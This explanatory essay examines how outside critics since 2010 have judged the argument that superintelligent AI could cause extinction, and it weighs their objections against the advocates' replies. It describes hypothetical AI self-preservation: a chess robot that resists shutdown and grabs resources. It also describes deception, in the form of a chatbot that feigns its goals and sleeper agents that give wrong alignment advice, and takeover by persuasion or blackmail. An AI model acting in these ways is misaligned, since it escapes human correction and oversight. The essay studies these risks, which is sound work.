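# How outside critics have judged the reasoning of AI-risk advocates about superintelligence

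## The argument for AI risk, and how to check a critic's account of it

A superintelligence would be an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, though the heads of several large AI companies say they intend to. Since the early 2000s, a small group of writers has argued that building one could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People outside that group have been judging the argument since about 2010. Some think one of its steps is false. Others doubt that the argument is why its advocates still believe the conclusion, and attribute the belief to the advocates' personalities, status, money, or a hope that resembles religion.

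For most of that time the dispute had a small audience. That changed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the panic that followed, as millions of people learned that AI researchers estimate the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or sometimes far more. The researchers' slang for such an estimate is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

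### The advocates and the outsiders

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been making the case for AI risk for longer than almost anyone. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an early statement of the institute's purpose, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that it aimed to prevent a catastrophe from runaway growth in machine intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted instead a powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for humans, which he called "friendly AI" in his early work. His essays on clear thinking also drew readers to the site LessWrong, and the network that grew around LessWrong and MIRI is known as the rationalist community.

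Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the argument its academic form in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is probably the community's most widely read essayist and is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that restates the case for the general public. Here, "AI-risk advocate" means anyone who argues publicly that superintelligence could cause extinction or permanent loss of control.

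An outside critic is one who does not belong to the rationalist community. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has exchanged letters with Alexander on the subject, is clearly an outsider. Many others are harder to classify. The journalist Jesse Singal defends the advocates against some of their critics, donates to effective altruism (a charity movement that overlaps with the rationalists) and knows some of the people involved. The reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine The Argument agrees with about half of it and has argued with Yudkowsky about the other half for years. Such people know the argument better than most outsiders do but are less independent of it.

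### Five premises

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three AI developers whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to". They have a point. The parts lie scattered over sixty years of papers and books by people who do not agree with one another, and any list is a reconstruction. Most versions, though, contain something like these five claims:

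1. AI systems that improve AI systems could produce rapid growth in AI ability, far past the human level (the intelligence explosion).
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Most goals give a capable agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources (instrumental convergence).
4. Developers grow modern AI systems by training and do not design them part by part, so they cannot reliably choose the goals that a system ends up with.
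5. If a superintelligence had goals that conflicted with human survival, humans could not stop it.

The advocates conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably, or at least quite possibly, destroy humanity.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough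 to tell them how to keep it under control. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends its quotation just before that proviso, even though keeping such machines under control is MIRI's whole subject. Good's opening sentence says that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, so he was not sounding an alarm.

Good's steps show how growth could feed on itself, but not how fast it would go. Yudkowsky later wrote a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and he treated this as an open problem. In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 list of his estimates on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He says it might fizzle out for lack of computing power, or it might "go vertical". A slow explosion would give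 people more time to notice and correct mistakes, but it would not refute the other four premises.

Orthogonality is the premise readers most easily overstate. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He argues that such skill can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi for ever. He anticipates the objection that a really intelligent being would grasp moral truth and act on it. Even if there are moral facts, and fully understanding them moves one to act, he replies, a system could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty that understanding requires. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence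 whatever goal they liked. Armstrong defends a still narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

So if orthogonality is true, we can't infer that an AI will be kind because it is very intelligent. The thesis doesn't establish how likely any actual system is to be unkind. Bostrom does add in his conclusion that a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. That is a separate claim about engineering, which he made before anyone had trained a large language model.

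The argument that even a machine that cares only about pi could endanger people rests on instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the pioneering version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which describes "drives", or tendencies that will be present in a sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". He explained them using a chess robot in a short conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot can't play chess once someone has switched it off, so if it is capable enough, it will act to prevent that. It will also guard its goals, because changing them would lead to less chess. More computers and more energy would mean more or better chess, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro compares the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, but his argument doesn't assume that the robot feels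 fear or malice.

He also borrows from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel for nothing. Omohundro thinks a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove such flaws until it behaved like the perfectly consistent agent of economic theory, which always picks the action with the highest expected value by its own standards.

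Bostrom makes a weaker claim than Omohundro, which a critic who has read only Omohundro will miss. Omohundro writes about almost every sufficiently powerful system, while Bostrom says that certain intermediate goals are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He dislikes the word "drive", since most people have good reason to file a tax return but nobody has a drive to do it. He doubts that there is a general pressure towards consistency, because an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. He lists cases in which an agent would change its own goals on purpose, for instance to make a promise credible. He also grants that rival superintelligences would complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet understands well. He makes fewer concessions about resources. Even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring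 material without limit to recheck its count, as long as the extra checks didn't require it to give up anything it cared about. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* notes the obvious exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

The fourth premise is the newest in this form. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but developers make a modern AI system by running gradient descent, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers a little at a time until the system's outputs score well on the training task. Nobody writes a goal into those numbers or can yet read one off them with confidence. This is why *Resources for Chapter 2*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the heading "Grown, Not Crafted". Alexander's review of the book on Astral Codex Ten explains its central comparison with human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people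 only to leave descendants, but produced creatures who want status, sugar and enlightenment and who use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to miss its target in the same way. Their example is Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In one variant, Mink becomes superintelligent and turns out to prefer artificial chat partners to human ones. In another, it prefers strings of gibberish that set off its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does. While it is still weak, Mink claims to want good chats with humans because that keeps its owners happy.

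This differs from an older account of the problem that critics still often encounter. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) begins its own five-step reconstruction of the case for AI risk with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. In the Midas version, people ask for the wrong thing and the machine provides it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry that people might ask for the right thing and training would still produce a machine that pursues something else. Pointing out that today's chatbots understand what people mean answers the Midas version, but it is a weaker reply to the example of Mink, which understands what its owners want but has different goals.

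To support the remaining claim, that humans would lose, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a modern army with one from the 1800s, and humans with every other animal. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts this part of the book and likens plans to contain a superintelligence to a five-year-old's plan to lock a parent in a bedroom and eat the ice cream. The review also identifies two assumptions that the book relies on but barely defends. The first is that nobody will soon build a system that is superintelligent at answering questions but has no long-term goals of its own, and the second is that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book concerns the first assumption. That seems right, because people who are calm about superintelligence mostly picture a better version of ChatGPT rather than a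 hostile machine they would have to outwit.

### How far the advocates disagree

The advocates share these premises more than they share a conclusion. In September 2025 Alexander wrote that MIRI's people are cagey about their figure but that it seems to be somewhere around 95 to 99 per cent. He gave his own as under 25. Two years earlier, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), he had said about 33, and had listed other people who take the danger seriously: the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2 per cent, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 10 to 20, Yudkowsky apparently above 90. (Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals match what people want.)

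In 2026, Alexander estimated the chances of more than one kind of catastrophe. He defines a point of no return, after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the safety work that companies now do, he puts the chance that the first AIs to pass that point would want to eliminate humanity at 20 per cent. If companies did only what ordinary corporate incentives encourage, he would put it at 50 per cent. He adds a 30 per cent chance that, if those AIs spare humanity, its future is permanently curtailed in some other way, for example under a dictator who controls the AIs. Read as a conditional probability, this brings the total to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44 per cent. A critic can fairly report Alexander's estimate as "one in five" or "nearly one in two", but has to say which outcomes the figure covers.

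Alexander and MIRI disagree mainly about whether AI will give people useful help before it becomes able to kill everybody. Many generations of AI will come between today's systems and one that dangerous, and some will be as capable as the best human scientists. Alexander expects people to get useful help from these intermediate systems, including help with alignment. The pessimist replies that some of them may be sleeper agents, which behave well while they wait for a better chance and would give convincing but wrong advice on alignment. Much depends on how soon AI systems acquire a single, consistent, long-range goal. If that happens at roughly the level of a clever human, Alexander expects people to die; if it happens only far above that level, he expects them to muddle through.

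MIRI wants a worldwide ban on the research, while Alexander says that most people in AI safety, himself included, are looking for the least bad incremental steps. An objection that lowered the estimated risk from 99 per cent to 20 would therefore seriously weaken Yudkowsky's case, but it would not change the position Alexander already holds.

### Four questions for a critic

A reader can check the accuracy of any critique by asking four questions. Does the critic name one of these premises? Do the advocates hold it? Does the critic answer the advocates' published reply? Is the conclusion about the claim or about the people who make it?

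A review of the 2025 book in Lawfare does well on the opening question, because each of its objections addresses a specific part of the argument. It calls the thesis unproven because the risk depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the popular complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now, using premises about hype, lobbying and political attention. Those premises could all be true even if all five premises of the risk argument were true too. The complaint may be a good one, but it is about the effects of talking about extinction.

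Whether advocates hold the premise depends on the advocate and the year. None of the writers above bases the argument on machines that hate people or wake up and rebel, so an objection to hatred or rebellion applies to none of them. An objection to near-certainty applies to Yudkowsky but not to Alexander. The year matters because the argument has changed. Alexander writes that people once feared nobody could teach a machine the full complexity of human values, and that language models now seem to know them.

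Critics should address published replies, within reason. Omohundro replied to "Just switch it off" in print with his example of a chess robot, and a critic who presents the suggestion as new has not read enough. Critics may reject the reply, but they have to say why. But the advocates have written so much that no outsider can be expected to know all of it. Bostrom's paper and book, together with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, seem a fair minimum. The Argument's reviewer, who knows the subject well, found it exasperating to search the online notes to Yudkowsky and Soares's book for missing steps, and the two authors are to blame for that.

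These checks test how well a critic understands the argument, not whether the critic is right about AI.

### Motive, testimony and the genetic fallacy

The question about claims and people needs the most explanation because many of the critiques are motive explanations, which explain why people hold a belief by their traits or interests rather than their evidence. Often the trait is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning guided by what someone wants to be true or benefits from believing.

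The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false because of how someone came to hold it. A man who learned the date of a battle from a bad novel may still have the right date. In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal discusses a current example called the Weirdo Argument. He writes that many people in AI safety are odd, and that some belong to a Berkeley scene of polyamory and sex parties, but that this is no reason to discount what they claim about AI.

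Advocates also speculate about why their opponents disagree. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classify sceptics by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and hope to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", although they also write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether a sceptic's argument hides an ulterior motive. Alexander, in his review of the 2025 book, guesses that people reject the case for AI risk because accepting it would change everything, which would be inconvenient. To his credit, he admits that a sceptic could explain his own views in a similar way: he met the AI argument in his twenties, when everybody needs a crusade, and now dismisses other alarming claims because he already has one. Both explanations are plausible, but neither bears on whether a chess robot has reason to avoid being switched off.

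Motive does bear on something, however, and a small calculation shows what. All the numbers in it are invented. A listener who cannot assess AI starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real. Then a group of experts issues a warning. The listener believes that such people would speak up with probability 0.9 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.1 if it were not. Picture 1,000 worlds that look the same to the listener. The danger is real in 50 of them, and the experts warn in 45 of those. It is absent in 950, and the experts warn in 95 of those. A listener who has heard the warning is in one of 140 worlds, and in 45 of them the danger is real. The probability has gone from 5 per cent to about 32:

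0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

Now the listener learns that warning pays. It brings the experts grants, attention and standing among their friends, so they would warn with probability 0.6 even if there were no danger. The false alarms go from 95 worlds to 570, and the same 45 true warnings now sit among 615:

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07

The warning that would have raised the listener's estimate to 32 per cent now raises it only to about 7. If the experts would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not there is danger, his estimate stays at 5 per cent. To lower it below that, a critic would have to show that the experts are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, and hardly anyone claims that.

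Additional warnings count as further evidence only to the extent that they are independent. Two experts who reached their views independently, each as reliable as the honest group above, should together raise the listener's estimate from 5 per cent to 81. If the second is repeating what the first told him, the estimate should stay at 32. The computer scientist Cal Newport may have been making a similar point in a column that Singal criticises. Newport argued that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders doesn't show that they have seen evidence others lack, because such talk is "representative of how Rationalists always think about A.I." Singal treats this as the Weirdo Argument. Read charitably, the passage he quotes looks more like a claim that the warnings share a source and would have been made even without new evidence, which is a good reason to give them less weight as testimony.

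The discount for self-interest applies to reassurance as well. Newport contrasted the rationalists with the calmer Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and Singal answers that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose alarm. Suppose a disinterested expert would call AI safe with probability 0.9 if it were safe and 0.1 if it were dangerous. Hearing that expert call it safe should lower a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If the speaker's business interests raise the second probability from 0.1 to 0.6, the estimate should fall only to about 3.4 per cent.

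None of this arithmetic applies to an argument that readers can check for themselves. Bostrom's reasoning about the 32 paperclips is published, so a reader can look for a faulty step without trusting him, and whether he was paid to write it has no bearing on whether a step is sound. Some premises are harder to check than others. Orthogonality and convergence are mostly matters of reasoning, but the claim that training cannot reliably fix a system's goals rests partly on experiments that few outsiders can run or judge. Most people therefore take some of that claim on trust, and it is fair to ask how reliable the people they trust are. It is even fairer to ask this about probabilities. Alexander wrote in 2023 that he went back and forth on his estimate more than he could justify, and that if forced he would say around 33 per cent, but nobody else can retrace the steps from the premises to that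 number.

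## Essays and talks that dispute the argument, from 2010 to the present

### Asking for the argument in writing

In 2010 Ben Goertzel, who designs AI systems, wrote a blog post answering people who had told him that his project would kill everybody. One of them had written that going ahead without complete certainty of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel called the view behind these messages the Scary Idea: anyone who builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's) without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He had looked for the case against his own work but could not find it. IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, also published the post.

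Goertzel was only partly an outsider. He had held the title of director of research at Yudkowsky's institute, which had helped fund his project, and he was still one of the institute's advisers. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear statement of the argument, so he assembled one from four claims. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. The second is that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might quickly drift into something with no respect for them. The third is that an AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"). The fourth is that a hard takeoff from a design that nobody has proved safe would probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

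Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the argument's claims. He found the claim about random minds plausible but agreed much less with the others. He thought human values were robust because they have kept changing and already take many forms. He expected AI to progress gradually to the level of a very intelligent human, with no hard takeoff until some AI had obviously reached that level. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he wanted a reason to think this was likely.

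Goertzel's reconstruction is fair but has two faults. When Yudkowsky calls human value fragile, he mainly means that a future could be worthless if it preserved most of what people care about but lacked one important part. Goertzel's point that human values have survived a lot of change doesn't answer this. He also leaves out instrumental convergence, except for a passing remark about machines that might reuse our molecules. Omohundro had presented the idea in 2008 at a conference in the series that Goertzel founded. Without it, a reader can't see why an indifferent machine would interfere with people.

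Goertzel was right that there was no written argument. Bostrom's paper on the subject came out two years later, and his book two years after that. Goertzel planned to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and then decide how far to go. Alexander now has a fairly similar hope, that people will learn enough from intermediate systems to muddle through.

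### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made a similar complaint with money at stake. He co-directed GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and he was explaining why it would not recommend Yudkowsky's institute. His best-known objection starts from Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, and the user can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent:

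- A tool calculates which action would do most to raise some quantity P, then shows the user that action and its likely results.
- An agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action.

Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to raise P, so the tool has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that the tool "wants" something. Nearly all the software he knew of worked this way or easily could. If programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can build a superintelligent adviser by leaving out the part that acts.

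Karnofsky read the advocates more closely than most outside critics have. He noticed that Omohundro's paper defines an AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, which assumes the point Karnofsky disputes. Yudkowsky had earlier told people who proposed a machine that only answers questions that it would still need goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky quoted this reply and explained why it didn't cover his case. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, saw a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. He put the point about tools in the second group.

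Yudkowsky then argued in a long reply that an adviser good enough to be worth having would propose plans that nobody can check, such as a DNA sequence said to make a protein that cures cancer. He added that scoring the machine on whether its predictions come true would create a new problem. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky also pointed out that computer scientists needed about thirty years to show that 20 moves are sometimes necessary and always enough to solve a Rubik's Cube. An adviser would have to do original research and write its own code to improve on work like that.

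He also denied that software naturally gives advice and waits. A car applies stability control without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. In response to the charge that the institute had neglected an obvious solution, he listed eminent people who had thought about dangerous AI, including I. J. Good, and said that none of them had considered tools the obvious answer.

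Yudkowsky's reply shows that leaving out the last step doesn't by itself make a superintelligent adviser safe. His reply is less convincing on whether such a system would ever have a reason to deceive, and he left open whether an adviser might be the best design in the end. In 2025, The Argument's reviewer raised largely the same objection as Karnofsky when writing about long-term goals.

Karnofsky also argued that even if the institute built an AI it believed was friendly, and a hundred brilliant people had checked the proof of its safety, the chance of disaster would still be above 90 per cent. His reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

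Karnofsky also doubted the organisation. He thought it had few impressive endorsements, and that its supporters seemed to consider themselves unusually rational without having achieved much to show it. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. It was reasonable for Karnofsky to judge the people as well as the argument, since he was deciding where donors should send money, but these criticisms don't bear on whether an AGI would be a tool or an agent.

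By 2016 Karnofsky had moved from sceptic to advocate, as he describes in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016). Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his longer account, gives the reasons. Mainly, he had come to a different view of why so few experts had endorsed the institute's arguments. In 2012 he had assumed that the experts knew of strong counterarguments, probably something like his distinction between tools and agents, and weren't bothering to state them. Then he moved to San Francisco, met people who worked in machine learning and found that their colleagues had mostly not thought about the question. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's book when it appeared, but many found its points new, and he saw none of them answer it with his distinction.

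Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say a listener gives the danger a 30 per cent chance of being real, and an expert who has studied the question would endorse the warning with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.1 if it isn't. The expert's silence should then lower the listener's estimate from 30 per cent to about 9:

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

If there is only a one in ten chance that the expert has studied the question, and an expert who hasn't studied it always stays silent, the same silence lowers the estimate only to about 28 percent. Karnofsky had treated experts who hadn't studied the question as if they had studied it and disagreed.

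Karnofsky also learned more about the technology. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it for success, and he came to think that this might make a working agent easier to build than a working tool. Deep learning had also made it harder to see how a program reaches its answers, and the tools he proposed depended on people being able to see this. He still saw some promise in tools and said he wasn't sure he had been right to change his mind. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy would make the subject a major priority. By then he counted himself a member of the effective altruism community, so he was no longer much of an outsider.

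### Cats, emus and a brilliant roommate

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a humorous critique of the argument in a conference talk in Zagreb in October 2016. The text of the talk is Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it in June.

Cegłowski disputes Bostrom's book and begins by reconstructing its argument from six premises: minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, minds far cleverer than ours are possible, hardware can still get much faster, an electronic mind would work at electronic speed, and such a mind would want to improve itself whatever its other goals. He then tells a story about a team that builds a robot to tell jokes. The robot spends a weekend rewriting itself, and on Monday the researchers die laughing, followed by everybody else. He acknowledges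 that this is a caricature of Bostrom's argument, explaining, "I am not trying to convince you of it, but vaccinate you against it".

MIRI's point-by-point reply from 2017, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, praises him for laying out the argument well but corrects his last premise, since Bostrom says only that self-improvement would help with many goals. Cegłowski also describes the paperclip machine as becoming sentient, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on sentience.

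Maciej Cegłowski uses examples involving animals to question how much power intelligence gives. Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, could not talk a cat into a carrier, and an AI on a server would also have only words to work with. Einstein could have used physical force and might still have failed. Cegłowski also points to the Australian troops who fought emus with machine guns in the 1930s and lost. MIRI replied that people are much easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than cats are. An AI with an internet connection could trade shares and employ staff, including someone to put a cat in a carrier. MIRI added that the more intelligent side tends to win repeated contests, as when people went from fighting rats with clubs to using traps, poison and birth control.

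MIRI has the stronger argument in this exchange, partly because of Cegłowski's own text. Later in the talk, he reproduces Bostrom's list of abilities an AI would need to take over the world, which includes hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The cats are relevant only to the list's item about manipulating people.

Cegłowski is stronger on motivation. He says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking and playing World of Warcraft, and he asks why a brilliant machine would want to conquer the galaxy. He rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis outright, arguing that complex minds probably have complex motives and that a paperclip maximiser would be more likely to write poems about paperclips than to destroy the universe. But Bostrom's thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it could be true even if Cegłowski is right about which are likely.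 MIRI gave the example of a company that maximises its net present value, a simple goal that generates very complicated behaviour. A machine that ranks its plans by the expected number of paperclips will build a factory rather than write poems.

MIRI partly accepted Cegłowski's roommate example, which suggests that a highly intelligent agent may have little ambition. It wrote that humans don't maximise anything, so engineers may be able to build machines with limited ambitions, but someone has to work out how, because "as much as possible" is easier to specify than "enough". This reasoning assumes that designers write the goal down. Developers who train a system and discover its goals afterwards might get a maximiser, an unambitious system or something nobody has imagined, and MIRI's reply doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is.

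Several of his arguments are about self-improvement. He argues that a surgeon could not become the best neurosurgeon in history by repeatedly operating on the part of their own brain that is good at neurosurgery. He says AI in 2016 was improving because companies fed large amounts of data to fairly simple networks, which had no obvious part to adjust. He also argues that children need years among other people before they can think well, and that the castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* included a genius but could not build a boat because most of what people can do is stored in their civilisation.

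MIRI answered that a program, unlike a person, can install a faster way of doing arithmetic, restart and work better, or copy itself onto more machines. On the point about childhood, it compared one doctor's experience with a health service's records. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 100,000 in twenty years. Britain's National Health Service sees about that many in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on one year of its records would have roughly fifty thousand years of medical experience. MIRI's other example was poor, because MIRI guessed that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had played about as many training games as he had. Its developers had actually trained it on a huge collection of human games and then had it play itself millions of times. The program learned in less time than a person but needed far more practice, which fits what Cegłowski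 said about data.

Cegłowski also complained that "general intelligence" has no fixed meaning, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity that can keep rising. MIRI thought little depends on the phrase, because whatever makes humans better than mice at building submarines also makes them better at particle physics. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, an academic paper, partly supports Cegłowski. It rejects ranking all minds on one scale and notes that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes depend on such a ranking. Sceptics should be careful too, since by the same reasoning a silly mistake by an AI doesn't prove that it lacks general intelligence.

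One of Cegłowski's objections supports the AI-risk advocates' case. He says people can't even build a secure webcam, and doubts they could write perfect ethics into a machine that keeps rewriting itself, when they get only one chance. Karnofsky had the same fear about friendly AI, and Yudkowsky would agree with most of it. MIRI called this difficulty a good reason not to try writing perfect ethics into a machine, and recommended limited tasks and designs that tolerate error. That was a retreat from the proofs that Goertzel had found implausible.

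### Visitors in robes

Cegłowski then turns from the argument to the people who believe it. He asks his listeners to imagine that people in robes come to the door and explain that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, a listener can't find a flaw in their case, but the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and the listener knows from experience that they are a cult. Cegłowski calls weighing the case on its merits the inside view and judging it by its form and context the outside view. For support he cites Scott Alexander, who noticed that one crank historian after another convinced him completely, and concluded that he couldn't trust his own sense of being convinced.

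Taking the outside view, Cegłowski calls belief in superintelligence a religion. He says atheists who can't believe in God can imagine building one, an AI that will be all-knowing and all-powerful, and either kind or the Devil. Believers hold that the end is near and everyone must act now, "And of course, they need money!" He counts four ways they hope to live forever: tiny medical machines might keep the body young, a computer might run a scan of the brain, an AI might rebuild the dead from other people's memories, and if the world is already a simulation, someone may have kept backups. He adds that believers who think the fate of the universe depends on them become grandiose, treat other people as minor characters and start to behave like the scheming machines they fear.

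In his 2016 talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", Maciej Cegłowski compares belief in superintelligence to religion. The grand hopes he describes come from the advocates themselves. He quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which the happiness of future minds, measured in tears of joy, fills the Earth's oceans again and again. But none of the premises in the case for AI risk depends on immortality, and as MIRI pointed out, a person can worry about AI and still think that nanotechnology will never work. The comparison to religion explains why people might want to believe the argument, so it can't count against a premise.

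MIRI replied that once a listener has heard the reasons for a claim, the strangeness of the person making it should count for little. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, it argued, and people have to look at the arguments and the results to find out which one can. It added that anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost money.

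That last point works only for listeners who can tell good reasons from bad ones. Someone who would believe anything a skilful speaker argued learns nothing from being persuaded. Cegłowski says he is such a person, and that late-night radio about UFOs used to terrify him so much that he would pull over under a streetlight. The outside view is a sensible policy for him, though it can't identify which step of the argument is wrong.

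Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it was fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment. MIRI conceded more to this criticism, agreeing that the difficulty of testing predictions was a huge problem. It said it tried to state its ideas precisely enough for others to show they were wrong.

MIRI also did what few in this dispute have done and listed beliefs that, if it gave them up, would make it much more sympathetic to him. It believed that a machine can gain power without gaining benevolence, and that more computing ability brings more power. It also believed that self-improvement could feed on itself with doubling times closer to weeks than to years, that companies have strong reasons to build agents that pursue a set objective, and that empathy is an extra that engineers could more easily leave out than put in. The belief about doubling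 times looks the most open to challenge, and a critic who builds AI systems attacked it later that year.

### Brains, octopuses and bottlenecks

François Chollet, who created the popular neural-network library Keras, published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's summary that there is no such thing as general intelligence, that the brain is one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and that the limit on people today is their environment. Cegłowski had made the same point with the castaways of Gilligan's Island. Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, and asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

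Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet concluded from this that intelligence can only mean skill at a particular kind of problem, as an octopus is skilled at being an octopus. He wrote that a human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that his critics offered only insults and stupid arguments, and Yudkowsky thought that he deserved better. His answer to the theorem is that nobody lives in an average over all possible problems. He explains this with an old rule for guessing how a coin will land. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

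(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a coin will next land heads as (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). The estimate is one half before any tosses, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. In a universe where every sequence of tosses was equally likely, the rule would do no better than always predicting even odds. In a universe where coins have steady biases, its estimate soon approaches the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73 per cent. A person is more general still. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate approaches one third, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each toss. Methods can therefore be more or less general in the world as it is, and the argument for AI risk requires only this.

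In reply to Chollet's octopus example, Yudkowsky suspects that people at a control panel could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learned to fly aeroplanes. He denies that he or Bostrom ever claimed a mind could solve problems independently of its surroundings. On that point, Chollet was attacking a view that the leading advocates don't hold. Yudkowsky does accept Chollet's description of a "seed AI", a first machine that designs its own successors, as roughly what he meant when he coined the term in 1998.

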